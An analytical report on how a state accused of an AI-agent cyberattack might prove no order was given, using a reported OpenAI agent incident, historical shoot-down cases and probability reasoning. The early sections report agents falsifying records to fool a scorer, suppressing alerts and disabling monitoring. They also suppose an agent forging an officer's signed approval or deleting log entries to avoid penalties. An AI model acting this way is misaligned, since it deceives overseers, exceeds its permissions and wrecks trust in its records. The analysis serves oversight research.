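Some of OpenAI's agents also falsified their own records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. In the reasoning they read, the agents were always trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

Most of the methods for protecting A's log assume that the likely forger is A's government or a thief. An AI agent that can reach the log or the signing keys is another possible forger, and its changes could help or harm its owner:

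| | A ordered the attack | Nobody ordered the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves the log alone | The log contains an order | The log contains no order |
| The agent changes the log | The order is missing, and A looks innocent | The log contains a forged order, and A looks guilty |

An agent might forge an order to complete its task, without meaning to incriminate A. Suppose A uses an output lock, which blocks unapproved commands to foreign networks. If the agent concludes that attacking the radar is the quickest way to stop an intruder, it would treat the missing approval as another obstacle. With access to Officer 7's key, it could write the approval itself. B would then find a valid signature on an attack order that Officer 7 had never seen.

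The agent might also delete a real order. If A's software penalized the agent for accepting tasks outside its usual limits, the agent could avoid the penalty by removing such a task from its record. A's leaders might then give B a log that shows no order, believing it to be accurate.

Checkpoints would not expose an approval that the agent forged before sending its command, because the false entry would be in the log from the start. A would do better to keep the log and the keys on separate machines that the agent can't reach, and to require an officer to take a physical action before the key will sign. But OpenAI also meant its agents to be isolated, so A would have to show B that the separation had worked during the attack. A design document would show only that A had intended it.

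If B found a gap in the log, a dishonest A could exploit this uncertainty by saying that the agent had made it. That could even be true. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed in October that agents it used internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. B should therefore want A to protect the log from the agent as carefully as from A's own officers. If A had not done so, B would be right to give the log little weight, whether or not it contained an order.

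### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues had more access than B could expect, but OpenAI decided much of what they could examine and publish:

| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI; the researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July |
| Excluded | Earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies |
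| Redactions | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry |
| Quotations | At most 30 excerpts of the agents' original reasoning; the private report to OpenAI had over 100 |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |

The excluded incidents matter most for a claim of innocence. A report on the week of the attack can show that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but an investigator would also need records of the May training runs to judge whether OpenAI had encouraged or ignored such behaviour. A's inspectors would likewise need records from well before the night of the attack.

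The researchers' access improved as the work went on. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited them back after they raised questions about how it had put the data together. After they noted in their second report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. A small part of the agents' communication and activity was still missing from the final data. If B received only a single delivery of files, it would have no such chance to find the gaps and ask for more.

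Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A's record for one night would be smaller if A had only one agent, unless that agent had made hundreds of copies of itself. In that case B would also need AI to search the record, and it would be unwise to use A's models, because they might overlook the entries that A wanted to hide.

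OpenAI had a broad right to redact the public report, but the researchers stated at the top that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A similar statement would let inspectors protect A's secrets while warning B if a redaction had changed the meaning of their report.

Wijk and colleagues also say that some of their drafting and editing decisions were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, though they stand by their conclusions. They had not seen OpenAI's own report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their task, so readers should not treat the two reports as a single account that outsiders fully checked. Inspectors who depended on A's goodwill for their next visit would feel similar pressure, which gives B a reason to want their access guaranteed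 before any attack.

### What California asked for

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public and endangered it with inadequate safeguards. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the description of the AI as "rogue". The state still has to prove these allegations.

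According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua, citing the same complaint, reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The missing incidents could have supported OpenAI's denial as well as hurt its reputation. If its agents had escaped control more than 80 times, it is more believable that they attacked Hugging Face on their own, but harder to believe that nobody could have foreseen the attack. A's file of earlier malfunctions would have the same two effects, so B could not tell from A's silence alone which effect A feared.

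California had served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Boone reports that he described an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the agents' behaviour and promised to keep cooperating with the attorney general.

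Both descriptions may be partly accurate, because OpenAI could have been open about one night and secretive about the months before it. It gave METR and Redwood Research more than a thousand unredacted transcripts about that night's incident, while California wanted to know about all incidents.

Other states have used their powers to set a wider scope. A subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defines the July intrusion using both OpenAI's account and Hugging Face's technical timeline. It also covers any other incident that month in which OpenAI's models or agents entered a computer, network or account without authorization, so OpenAI cannot limit its answer to the attack it has already admitted. B could use a similar definition in a request to A, but A could refuse.

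State attorneys general also warned OpenAI that it could face sanctions if it failed to preserve documents, according to Forkast. Such a warning gives a company a reason to keep its records. No court could readily threaten A's cyber command in the same way in the days after an attack, so A would have to promise to preserve records in an earlier agreement, and witnesses would have to hold enough hashes to reveal a breach.

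### Differences between a company and a state

OpenAI's denial was easier to believe than A's would be, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to want the attack. It gained little from breaking into Hugging Face and exposed itself to lawsuits. California's complaint accuses OpenAI of carelessness and deception, and its account of the attack does not depend on anyone having ordered it. No opponent has therefore tried hard to prove that OpenAI's records omit a secret order, whereas B would look for such an omission in A's records.

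Waiting was also less dangerous for Hugging Face than it would be for B. OpenAI has no army, so the intrusion could not be the start of an invasion, and Hugging Face could repair its systems while the investigation continued. The report by Wijk and colleagues appeared 44 days after the attack ended, which is longer than B could wait.

An AI company's agents can nevertheless attack a government. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's agents have also attacked foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. A government attacked this way could ask the company for its logs, and perhaps ask an American court or regulator to help obtain them. If the agents belonged to the American armed forces instead, it would be asking the American government for evidence about its own armed forces.

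## How governments have received records offered as exculpation

When an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the best evidence of why was on the ship's own tapes. That case and four others show how rivals have reacted to records that might clear an accused state. Four of the five disputes were over airliners, one was over a stray missile, and none involved an AI agent.

### Korean Air Lines 007: recorders hidden for nine years

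On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people aboard. The Soviet government first said only that an intruding aircraft had flown on towards the Sea of Japan. On 6 September it admitted the attack, but said the airliner had been on an American spying mission and that Soviet pilots could not have known it was civilian.

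This account could be checked against three sets of records. The United States and Japan had intercepted the Soviet pilots' radio messages. The Soviet Union had tapes of its own commanders. The airliner's two flight recorders, one for cockpit voices and one for data such as the aircraft's heading, were on the seabed.

Soviet searchers found the flight recorders on 20 October 1983. The defence minister and the head of the KGB advised keeping them secret, because either side could use the data to support its own view of the flight. They also feared the data would confirm that the fighter had not called the airliner by radio or fired visible warning shots.

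Soviet diplomats tried to avoid debating the records. Martynov (1992), in *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)*, reviewed the foreign ministry's files and found instructions to dismiss the American intercepts as fabricated and not to discuss whether they were authentic. The embassy in Washington was to say that the government had further proof of spying but could not publish it because it was secret. Britain and Serbia similarly cited security when they withheld papers from the International Court of Justice. In November, when the flight recorders were already in Moscow, Soviet investigators told the head of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, that a lack of information from other governments was holding up their work.

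These tactics had some success. In March 1984, 20 members of the agency's council voted to condemn the use of force, two voted against and nine abstained. According to the files Martynov reviewed, the council's president told a Soviet official that many developing countries saw some basis for the claim of a deliberate intrusion. The official may have made the remark sound more favourable than it was, but the votes suggest some governments were not ready to choose between the two accounts.

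Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, released the evidence in stages. In October 1992 he gave American and Korean delegations cockpit transcripts and said he regretted that his country "did not tell the truth" (The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Hands KAL Data to South Korea, U. S*). Korean officials complained that they had received a transcript but not the recorder, and one said it contained nothing new (The Moscow Times' *Koreans, Japanese Want More From KAL Data*). In November, Yeltsin apologized in Seoul and handed over what the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin to Seoul* (1992) described as the flight recorders, but according to ICAO, South Korea received the armoured containers and a copy of the voice tape. ICAO did not obtain the original tapes until 8 January 1993.

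Russia promised in writing that these tapes were "original and unaltered", and handed them over in front of the press and representatives of the United States, Japan and South Korea (ICAO (1993)). The promise alone was worth little from a government whose predecessor had denied having the tapes. French experts therefore examined them for the agency, and ICAO describes three of the checks:

1. The magnetic tracks on the voice tape had the width and spacing that the airliner's model of recorder would produce.
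2. Electrical interference from the power supply ran through the recording without a change in frequency, which an edit might have caused.
3. The crew's long-range radio calls matched Tokyo air traffic control's tape, and their timing matched the moments when the data recorder showed somebody pressing the transmit key.

The third check was the hardest to defeat because a forger would have had to make two tapes from the aircraft agree with a third that Japan had kept since 1983. The investigators could also compare records from both governments. The United States supplied the National Security Agency's transcript of the fighters' radio messages, as ICAO notes, and Russia supplied tapes of Soviet pilots and command centres.

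The evidence supported part of the Soviet account and refuted the rest. ICAO concluded that the airliner's autopilot had held one magnetic heading almost from take-off and that the crew had not known they were off course, which largely undermined the Soviet claim that the plane was spying. No Soviet unit had tried to reach the crew by radio. But the command centres had assumed that the aircraft was an American RC-135, a military reconnaissance plane, and mistook its climb for an attempt to escape. For nine years, the Soviet Union had hidden tapes that supported its claim of mistaken identity, along with the recorders that disproved its other claims.

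The fighter pilot, Gennadiy Osipovich, told the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1991 that he had seen two rows of windows and known that the plane was a civilian type, but had not told his controllers because they did not ask. Even a complete tape of the radio traffic could therefore show what the commanders believed, but not what the pilot had seen.

The other governments accepted the result. In its *Resolution Adopted by the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1993), the agency's council declared the investigation complete and thanked all the states concerned for their "full co-operation". Some private doubts remained, partly because nobody could explain why both recorders had stopped 104 seconds after the attack. The American military had also reused radar tapes from Alaska that might have shown the start of the airliner's error. A government lawyer first said the tapes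 were reused 15 days after the attack, then corrected the figure to 30 hours.

### USS Vincennes: accurate data and a mistaken crew

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The United States admitted the attack the same day. Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior military officer, said the aircraft had been descending towards the ship at high speed and outside the normal air corridor, so the crew had taken it for an attacking fighter.

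The ship's Aegis combat system had automatically recorded what its radar detected. The tapes showed that the airliner was climbing, inside the corridor and sending a civilian identification code. Several crew members had reported the opposite. A Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty concluded that these crew members had misread or misremembered their displays under stress, because they expected an attack and were already fighting Iranian gunboats.

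The Pentagon published a censored version of Fogarty's report in August 1988. ICAO also investigated and received information from the US government, but Iran had no chance to examine the original tapes or question the crew.

There was good reason to believe the tapes, because they contradicted the government that released them. A navy forging its data would have shown the airliner descending. Iran could argue that the attack was deliberate without disputing the data. It said that a ship whose radar had correctly tracked a climbing civilian aircraft could hardly have mistaken it for a diving fighter. Iran added that even a mistake would have been reckless enough to be an international crime.

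The two governments disagreed about what the crew had believed, but the tapes recorded only what the equipment had detected, so the evidence for an honest mistake was mostly the crew's own testimony. State A might have the same problem if its log recorded that the agent had correctly labelled its target as an air-defence radar. State A would call this proof of a malfunction, since its orders excluded such targets, while State B would call it proof that the agent had found the target it was sent to find.

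Other American conduct made the explanation harder for Iran to accept. Washington had said that the *Vincennes* was in international waters, but Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that it had been in Iranian waters. The Navy did not punish the captain and later gave him a medal for his time in command.

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. They settled in 1996, when the United States expressed deep regret and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability. Iranian leaders continued to call the attack deliberate after the settlement.

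### Flight MH17: papers from a missile factory

A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. Russia denied any part in it. Investigators from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine said in May 2018 that the launcher belonged to a Russian army brigade. They displayed missile parts and their serial numbers and asked the public for information about them.

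In September 2018 the Russian defence ministry produced factory and delivery papers for those numbers. According to the papers, a factory near Moscow built the missile in 1986 and sent it that December to a Soviet unit in western Ukraine. The ministry said that the unit later became part of Ukraine's forces and that the missile never returned to Russia.

Russia had kept the papers itself, and it published them four months after the investigators had made public the numbers they would need to contain. Nobody outside Russia held an earlier copy or a hash to check them against. Even if every page was genuine, a record of a delivery in 1986 could not establish who had the missile 28 years later.

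The investigators replied that they would study the papers once they received them, and added that some of Russia's earlier information had been factually inaccurate. In 2014, for example, the defence ministry presented radar data as evidence of a Ukrainian fighter near the airliner, but other radar data it presented in 2016 showed no such aircraft. This inconsistency gave investigators good reason to treat the 2018 papers with caution.

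In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian in absentia of murder, and acquitted a third Russian. It found that the launcher had come from Russia and returned there after the attack, based on evidence that included intercepted telephone calls, photographs, videos and witness accounts. The missile's delivery in 1986 did little to counter the evidence of where the launcher had been in July 2014. The court thought the crew had probably meant to hit a military aircraft, but did not consider this an excuse. In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible. Russia rejected both judgments.

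Governments accepted the flight recorders from the same crash much more readily, although these had also passed through suspect hands. A leader of the Russian-backed separatists gave them up within days, and Britain received them for examination a day later. Dutch investigators found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the voice recorder, Malaysiakini reported. The separatists had held the recorders only briefly, and experts could examine the originals. But the recorders also did little to identify who had fired, so accepting them did little damage to anyone's position.

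### Flight PS752: Canada reaches its own finding

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had attacked American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. For three days it blamed a technical fault in the aircraft. After Canada and other governments said their intelligence pointed to a missile, Iran admitted shooting down the airliner and attributed it to human error.

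Iran held the flight recorders for six months before sending them to France, where experts from several countries were present when the data was read. The recorders showed that the aircraft had been flying normally until the first missile exploded, and that the crew were still talking afterwards. This refuted the claim of a technical fault, but the data could not show why anyone had fired.

The missile unit held the evidence for that question. Iran's final report, in March 2021, said soldiers had moved the unit and failed to realign its radar, so its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran therefore seemed to be approaching the city. The operator could not reach the command centre and fired without permission. Outsiders could not inspect the launcher, its settings or its communications to check any of this.

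Canada, which had lost 55 citizens, had its own forensic team examine the case using public material and classified intelligence, but without access to Iran's witnesses or military records. In June 2021 the team reported that it had found no evidence that Iranian officials had ordered or planned the attack. It concluded that the operator had probably acted alone after mistaking the airliner for a hostile target. The team still held Iran's authorities fully responsible because their recklessness and incompetence had made the mistake possible, and it criticized Iran's report for offering too little evidence.

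This is the closest of the five cases to what A wants from B. The accuser's own experts accepted that nobody senior had given an order, but they relied on Canadian evidence. Iran's report gained little credit even where its account broadly matched theirs. The finding also depends on how likely Canada was to have overheard an order, as does any conclusion drawn from a missing intercept.

A month earlier, an Ontario court had reached a different conclusion in a lawsuit by victims' relatives, finding that the missile attack was probably intentional and amounted to terrorism. Iran did not appear in court to defend itself. In 2023, two years after the Canadian team found no evidence of an order, Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice.

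### The BrahMos missile: an inquiry behind closed doors

On 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile crossed into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force had tracked it for about seven minutes, so Pakistan knew the missile's course and origin.

India said nothing until 11 March, the day after Pakistan's military publicly described the incident. It then expressed regret, ordered an internal inquiry and said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental launch.

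Pakistan called the explanation too simple and demanded a joint investigation. It asked what safeguards India had against accidental launches, why India had not warned it immediately, and whether India's armed forces or "rogue elements" had been handling the missile. Answering most of these questions required records held inside India. The United States, which had friendlier relations with India, also had no published launch record to rely on, but it said within days that it had no indication of anything other than an accident.

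In August 2022 India announced that the inquiry had blamed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures, and that the government had dismissed them. India did not publish the evidence. Pakistan rejected the findings as inadequate and repeated its demand for a joint investigation. India's explanation had also changed from a technical malfunction to human error. Both could be true, but Pakistan had no way to check how the two were related.

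More detail came out because one of the dismissed officers went to court. The air force told the judges that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged in, which made a launch possible. A rival state learned this through an employment dispute rather than a disclosure meant to reassure it.

### What acceptance seems to have depended on

Five chosen cases cannot establish a rule. These disputes are well known partly because they were bitter, and a government that quietly accepts a rival's explanation may leave no public trace of having done so. The cases do at least show which simple explanations fail:

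| Case | When the accused state admitted the act | Outside access to its main record | Response to its account |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAL 007 | After five days | Full, but nine years late | Other governments accepted the investigators' findings |
| *Vincennes* | The same day | Partial | Iran continued to call the attack deliberate |
| MH17 | Never | Russia chose which papers to show | Investigators and courts blamed Russia |
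| PS752 | After three days | Flight recorders only, not the missile unit | Canada's team found no evidence of an order, but blamed Iran |
| BrahMos | After two days | None | Pakistan demanded a joint inquiry |

The *Vincennes* tapes were accurate, detailed and embarrassing to the United States, but they did not persuade Iran. Prompt admission was not enough either, since the United States admitted its attack faster than any of the other states admitted theirs. India's admission may have helped to keep Pakistan calm, but so might the fact that the missile was unarmed.

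Independent access is a better explanation for why governments accepted a record. Flight 007's recorders provided the only record that every government involved accepted, and the only one that all of them could watch experts test, against tapes that Russia had never held. OpenAI likewise gained some credibility by letting outsiders read its agents' transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. But access to the recorders came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when Yeltsin could blame a former government and wanted better relations with Washington and Seoul. Fitzwater, the White House press secretary, presented the release of the documents as a benefit of the new relationship between the two countries. Better relations therefore made the access possible and probably also made the findings easier to accept, so this case cannot show how much of the acceptance was due to the access itself.

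The accusers were also persuaded largely by their own intelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet*, American officials quickly concluded in 1983 that the Soviet Union did not know it was attacking an airliner, ten years before the Soviet tapes confirmed this. Canada's team also relied on its own sources. A's record might therefore be most useful if B's analysts can compare it with what they already know, as the Tokyo tape was compared with the cockpit recording.

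A government's public statements may differ from what its analysts believe. While American intelligence was reaching its conclusion, President Reagan told congressional leaders that there was "definite proof" of an intentional attack on a civilian plane. B's leaders might also keep accusing A after their own experts had accepted A's log, because the accusation was useful at home or in negotiations. A could then have persuaded B's advisers on retaliation even though B's public statements had not changed.

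Nobody had cryptographically sealed the record beforehand in any of the five cases, so they do not directly test the methods A might use. Sealing would have made little difference to the *Vincennes* dispute, where Iran accepted the data but rejected the American interpretation. It would not have forced the Soviet Union to hand over the recorders. For MH17, a hash of the delivery papers from before 2014 could have shown that Russia did not write them to fit the published numbers, but not who held the missile on the day. Sealing might have helped Iran and India more. A sealed log of the Iranian missile unit's failed calls to its command centre, or of the connectors on India's launcher, would have been evidence on the point in dispute, if either government had been willing to show it.

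## How far the evidence should move a rival

Suppose A shows B a sealed log from the night of the attack, and B's experts find no order to attack the radar and no sign of tampering. How much this should change B's mind depends on how often an innocent state could show such a log and how often a guilty one could. Nobody has measured either rate, so the figures below are only illustrative.

### What a clean log is worth

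Before seeing the log, B is 80% sure that A ordered the attack. It expects a clean log after 90% of unordered attacks, but also after 60% of ordered ones. Over 100 nights like this one, the numbers would be:

| | A ordered the attack | Nobody ordered it | Chance that A ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nights | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Nights with a clean log, if 60% of ordered attacks leave one | 48 | 18 | 48 of 66, or 73% |
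| Nights with a clean log, if 5% of ordered attacks leave one | 4 | 18 | 4 of 22, or 18% |

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. In the second row, a clean log is 1.5 times as likely if A is innocent as if A is guilty (90 divided by 60), so B should hardly change its mind. In the third row, it is 18 times as likely, so B should think that A probably gave no order.

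The 80% reflects everything B believed beforehand, such as that A was hostile and that the radar had military value. It may be too high, because, as Reinhold and Reuter warn, a victim with little evidence tends to blame the usual suspect. No safeguard on A's log changes this starting figure. The better log would lower B's estimate to 5% if B had started at 50%, but only to 51% if B had started at 95%.

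The 90% falls short of 100% because an innocent state may have a broken recorder, a vaguely worded order or an agent that forged an approval. Reliable equipment and precise permissions would raise the figure, but even if every innocent state could produce a clean log, B's belief would fall only from 73% to 71%.

The 60% covers every way A could order an attack and still have a clean log. Checkpoints held by outsiders stop A from rewriting an order afterwards, an input lock stops an officer from using an unregistered laptop, and sealed training records make it harder to plant the order months ahead. But if half of all guilty governments would give the order by telephone, even perfect checkpoints could not bring the figure below 50%. To get it down to 5%, A needs records it does not control and a safeguard against each easy way around them.

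Keeping a log also carries a risk for an innocent A. If the log is not clean, B's belief that A ordered the attack should rise from 80% to 94%, even on the weaker assumptions.

### Planners who know what B will believe

The 5% would soon rise. Once B starts to believe clean logs, a government planning a deniable attack has a reason to learn how to fake one. If planners could do this for half of their attacks, B's belief after a clean log should be 69%, and B would be badly misled if it still used the old figure. B therefore has to consider what a government could fake after studying the scheme for years.

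A planner might not need to fake the log. Suppose A's officials want B's radar disabled but don't want to order it. They reward the agent in training for speed and leave a gap in the limits on its network access. They have a contractor break into A's logistics network through a computer beside the radar. The agent follows the intruder and shuts the radar down. Officer 7 knows nothing of the plan and can honestly say so. If B's experts replay the log, the agent may attack again, which would seem to confirm that it malfunctioned.

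Staging a malfunction has drawbacks for A that ordering an attack does not. If the bait worked only 30% of the time, A would need five attempts for an 83% chance of at least one success. Each failure might leave traces on B's network as well as A's, so B should ask about the weeks before the attack. A also could not be sure when the agent would attack, so the method suits occasional sabotage better than the opening minutes of an air raid. It would be harder to use twice, because B would expect A to have closed the gap after the first "accident".

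Fear of losing credibility, which Reinhold and Reuter count on to discourage cheating, would stop only some planners. Suppose A values its future credibility at $10 billion and sees a 30% chance of exposure. It should then forgo any deniable attack worth less than $3 billion to it. But the leaders who order an attack may not be the ones who lose credibility when it is exposed. The Soviet government that hid Korean Air Lines 007's flight recorders no longer existed when the concealment became public.

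### Signals that a guilty state would find harder to send

A could support its log with actions that cost it something. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find that paying a cost up front is a poor signal in that setting, because an aggressive state gains more from being believed and will gladly pay it too. The same reasoning applies to excuses after an attack:

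| A's action | Why a guilty A might do it anyway | What would make it more convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting the agent down | The agent has done its job, or another copy is still running | B can confirm that every copy has stopped |
| Admitting inspectors | A has already hidden the evidence | The inspectors choose which rooms to search and whom to interview |
| Paying compensation | It is cheaper than suffering a reprisal | A also leaves a deposit, which it loses if an order comes to light |
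| Punishing those at fault | A junior officer can take the blame | A punishes people senior enough to have known of any order |

Shutting down the agent is the most urgent step for B's safety, but it is weak evidence of innocence and hard to see from outside. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) points out that most cyber forces can reach full strength without visible preparations, so a rival cannot watch them stand down as it could watch troops return to barracks.

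Inspectors are more informative because a guilty state has more to lose from their visit. The visit would expose some of A's secrets whether or not A was guilty, but only a guilty A would risk B finding the order.

A deposit works in a similar way. Suppose A places $1 billion with a neutral bank for ten years. If an order to attack has a 30% chance of being discovered, a guilty A should expect to lose $300 million. If an innocent A has a 2% chance of losing the deposit through a mistaken finding, it should expect to lose $20 million. Patell and Guest count such escrow arrangements among the more promising signals, but warn that they have little precedent and the sums may be too small when the stakes are very high.

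Punishment may be informative even when A intends it only for show, because a punished officer has a reason to talk, as the court case over the BrahMos launch showed. A government that had secretly ordered an attack would take a large risk by punishing the people who knew about the order.

Admitting fault in public would also disadvantage A. According to *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict*, a government that accepts its share of the blame finds it harder to rally its own people for more fighting. That would be a serious drawback if A planned further attacks, but a minor one if it did not.

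### How sure B needs to be

Supporters of such records do not claim that they would settle whether a state ordered an attack. Reinhold and Reuter say only that the information could change how the victim judges the situation, and Altmann's suggestion that rivals deposit hashes with an intermediary is similarly modest. Their best argument is that the accused state only has to bring the victim's belief that it ordered the attack below the level at which the victim would retaliate.

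That level depends on which mistake B fears more. If retaliating against an accident would be twice as bad for B as letting a deliberate attack pass, B should retaliate only when it is more than 67% sure the attack was deliberate. If B was 80% sure before seeing a log, it would still retaliate after the weaker log, which lowers its confidence to 73%, but not after the better one, which lowers it to 18%. If B started at 70%, even the weaker log would be enough to hold it back, by lowering its confidence to 61%. Patell and Guest make the same point about preventive war, which a rival might decide against even if it is only partly reassured.

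Sceptics reply that states act on their interests, and this objection is strong when one mistake seems far worse than the other. If B thinks leaving a deliberate attack unanswered would be ten times as bad as a mistaken reprisal, it should retaliate whenever it is more than 9% sure the attack was deliberate, and it would do so even with the better log. No log would restrain leaders who wanted a war anyway.

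Prior beliefs can also distort how B reads the evidence. In August 1964, after North Vietnamese boats had attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin, ambiguous signs suggested a second attack two days later. President Johnson used the reports to justify escalating the war, although the second attack probably never happened. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* uses the case to warn that people in a conflict tend to read unclear information as proof of more hostility, and that cyberattacks make this worse. A suspicious B might estimate that 40% of guilty states could produce A's log when the true figure was 5%. After seeing the log, B would then put the probability that A ordered the attack at 64% instead of 18%.

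However, B usually has options between doing nothing and going to war, so a log that does not prevent a response might still reduce it. The same paper recommends answering an attack with something slightly milder, a strategy called generous tit-for-tat. If two states always answer attacks with equal force, one accident can set off an endless exchange, but the exchange dies down if each reply is milder than the last. B could apply this to A by imposing sanctions at 73% and demanding only compensation at 18%.

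### Whether B can wait for the evidence

A's log is useless if B retaliates before anyone has read it. Kastelic (2022), in *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, warns that the factual investigation may take a long time, so governments that decide hastily can blame the wrong state. Haste could also lead B to mistake an accident for an attack that A ordered.

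The economist Thomas Schelling considered a similar danger during the Cold War. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) argues that decisions cause wars, though accidents can trigger those decisions. A government that suspects an attack is under the most pressure to act when it would gain a great deal by striking first or might lose its weapons by waiting. Schelling's remedy was to build forces that could survive a surprise attack, so that a government could take time to find out what had happened. For B, that might mean keeping spare radars and spreading its aircraft over several airfields.

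B could also keep its forces on alert while it examined the log, but not indefinitely. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling observes that aircraft run out of fuel and crews get tired. A government that cannot keep up its alert may feel that it has to strike before the alert ends, so A has a deadline. If B can stay on full alert for four days, a log that arrives on the third day may still prevent a reprisal, but an inquiry that takes a month will not. Ending the alert is also dangerous, because whichever side relaxes first is briefly more exposed.

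Waiting also produces evidence. Suppose half of all ordered attacks on a radar would lead to an air raid within a day, and no accidental ones would. If a day passes without a raid, B's estimate of the probability that A ordered the attack, which was 73% after the weaker log, should fall to 57%. B can observe this even if it distrusts A's records.

### Excuses, carelessness and deterrence

If B excuses A because nobody ordered the attack, A has less reason to prevent the next accident. Suppose A's agent has a 10% chance each year of attacking B by mistake, and each attack does $50 million of damage. A better lock would cost A $2 million a year and cut the chance to 2%. If A has to pay for the damage, the lock saves it an average of $4 million a year, which is more than the lock costs. If B also excuses A from paying, A saves nothing by buying the lock.

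B can avoid this by accepting A's denial and still demanding payment. If A's log is clean, B might then forgo an air strike but still make A pay for the radar. Kastelic notes that international law lets an injured state take countermeasures to end a wrongful act and obtain reparations. These measures must be proportionate, involve no force, and be reversible as far as possible. Reversible measures suit B when it is unsure, because it can withdraw them if better evidence clears A.

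Deterring deliberate attacks is more difficult. If B spares every state with a clean log, the share of ordered attacks that leave one is also a planner's chance of escaping reprisal:

| B's policy over the same 100 nights | Ordered attacks that escape reprisal | Accidents that B punishes as attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore logs and always retaliate | 0 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
| Spare A if the weaker log is clean | 48 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
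| Spare A if the better log is clean | 4 of 80 | 2 of 20 |

The sceptics are therefore right about weak logs, which would let most guilty planners escape. With the better log, B gives up little deterrence and avoids 18 mistaken reprisals. But the table assumes that planners do not adapt. If they learned to stage malfunctions successfully, the figures in the third row would move closer to those in the second.

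Refusing every excuse is also dangerous. Schelling argued that deterrence has to work on a frightened government as well as a calculating one, so holding back must look safer than striking first. If A knew that B would retaliate for any attack, whatever the cause, A's leaders might respond to their own agent's mistake by attacking B before B could hit back. If A might be able to clear itself, its leaders have a reason to call B instead.

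### Persuading somebody other than B

B's allies may accept the log even if B's government rejects it. Kastelic advises governments to examine the evidence critically before they join another state's accusation. An ally that initially saw a 50% chance that A ordered the attack would lower that to 5% after seeing the better log, and might then refuse to impose sanctions or let B use its airfields. Neutral states could also press B to wait. But support from A's friends would be weak evidence of the log's quality, because they might accept a poor log just as readily as B's friends would reject a good one.

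Opinion inside B could also matter. Politicians who opposed a reprisal could cite a published log, although a frightened public might not listen to evidence from the enemy. In A, leaders might face little anger at home for lying to a rival. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

In some crises, A would do better to show B the log privately. In 2007, Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building, and Syria did not acknowledge the attack because any response would have risked a wider conflict. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* gives this as an example of how silence can prevent escalation. If B's public doesn't know why the radar failed, seeing the log privately might help B's leaders justify inaction to their generals. A published log would reach B's allies, but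 it would also tell B's public about the attack, and the leaders might then feel forced to respond.

The log would be useful to A's own leaders too, who may not know on the first morning whether an officer gave the order.

### What an agreement before a crisis would change

Schelling distinguished between inspection to catch a state that is hiding something and inspection to let a state prove the truth when it wants its rival to know it. The first can rely on years of finding nothing suspicious, but the second needs positive evidence within hours, because in a crisis there is no time to follow up leads. Schelling was mainly concerned with showing that a nuclear attack was not under way, which is easier than showing that nobody gave an order in the past.

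A could use this approach to answer B's most urgent question, whether more attacks are coming. It might invite observers from B to see A's bombers parked without fuel or weapons. That would give B time to study the log, though it would not show who was responsible for the 03:12 attack.

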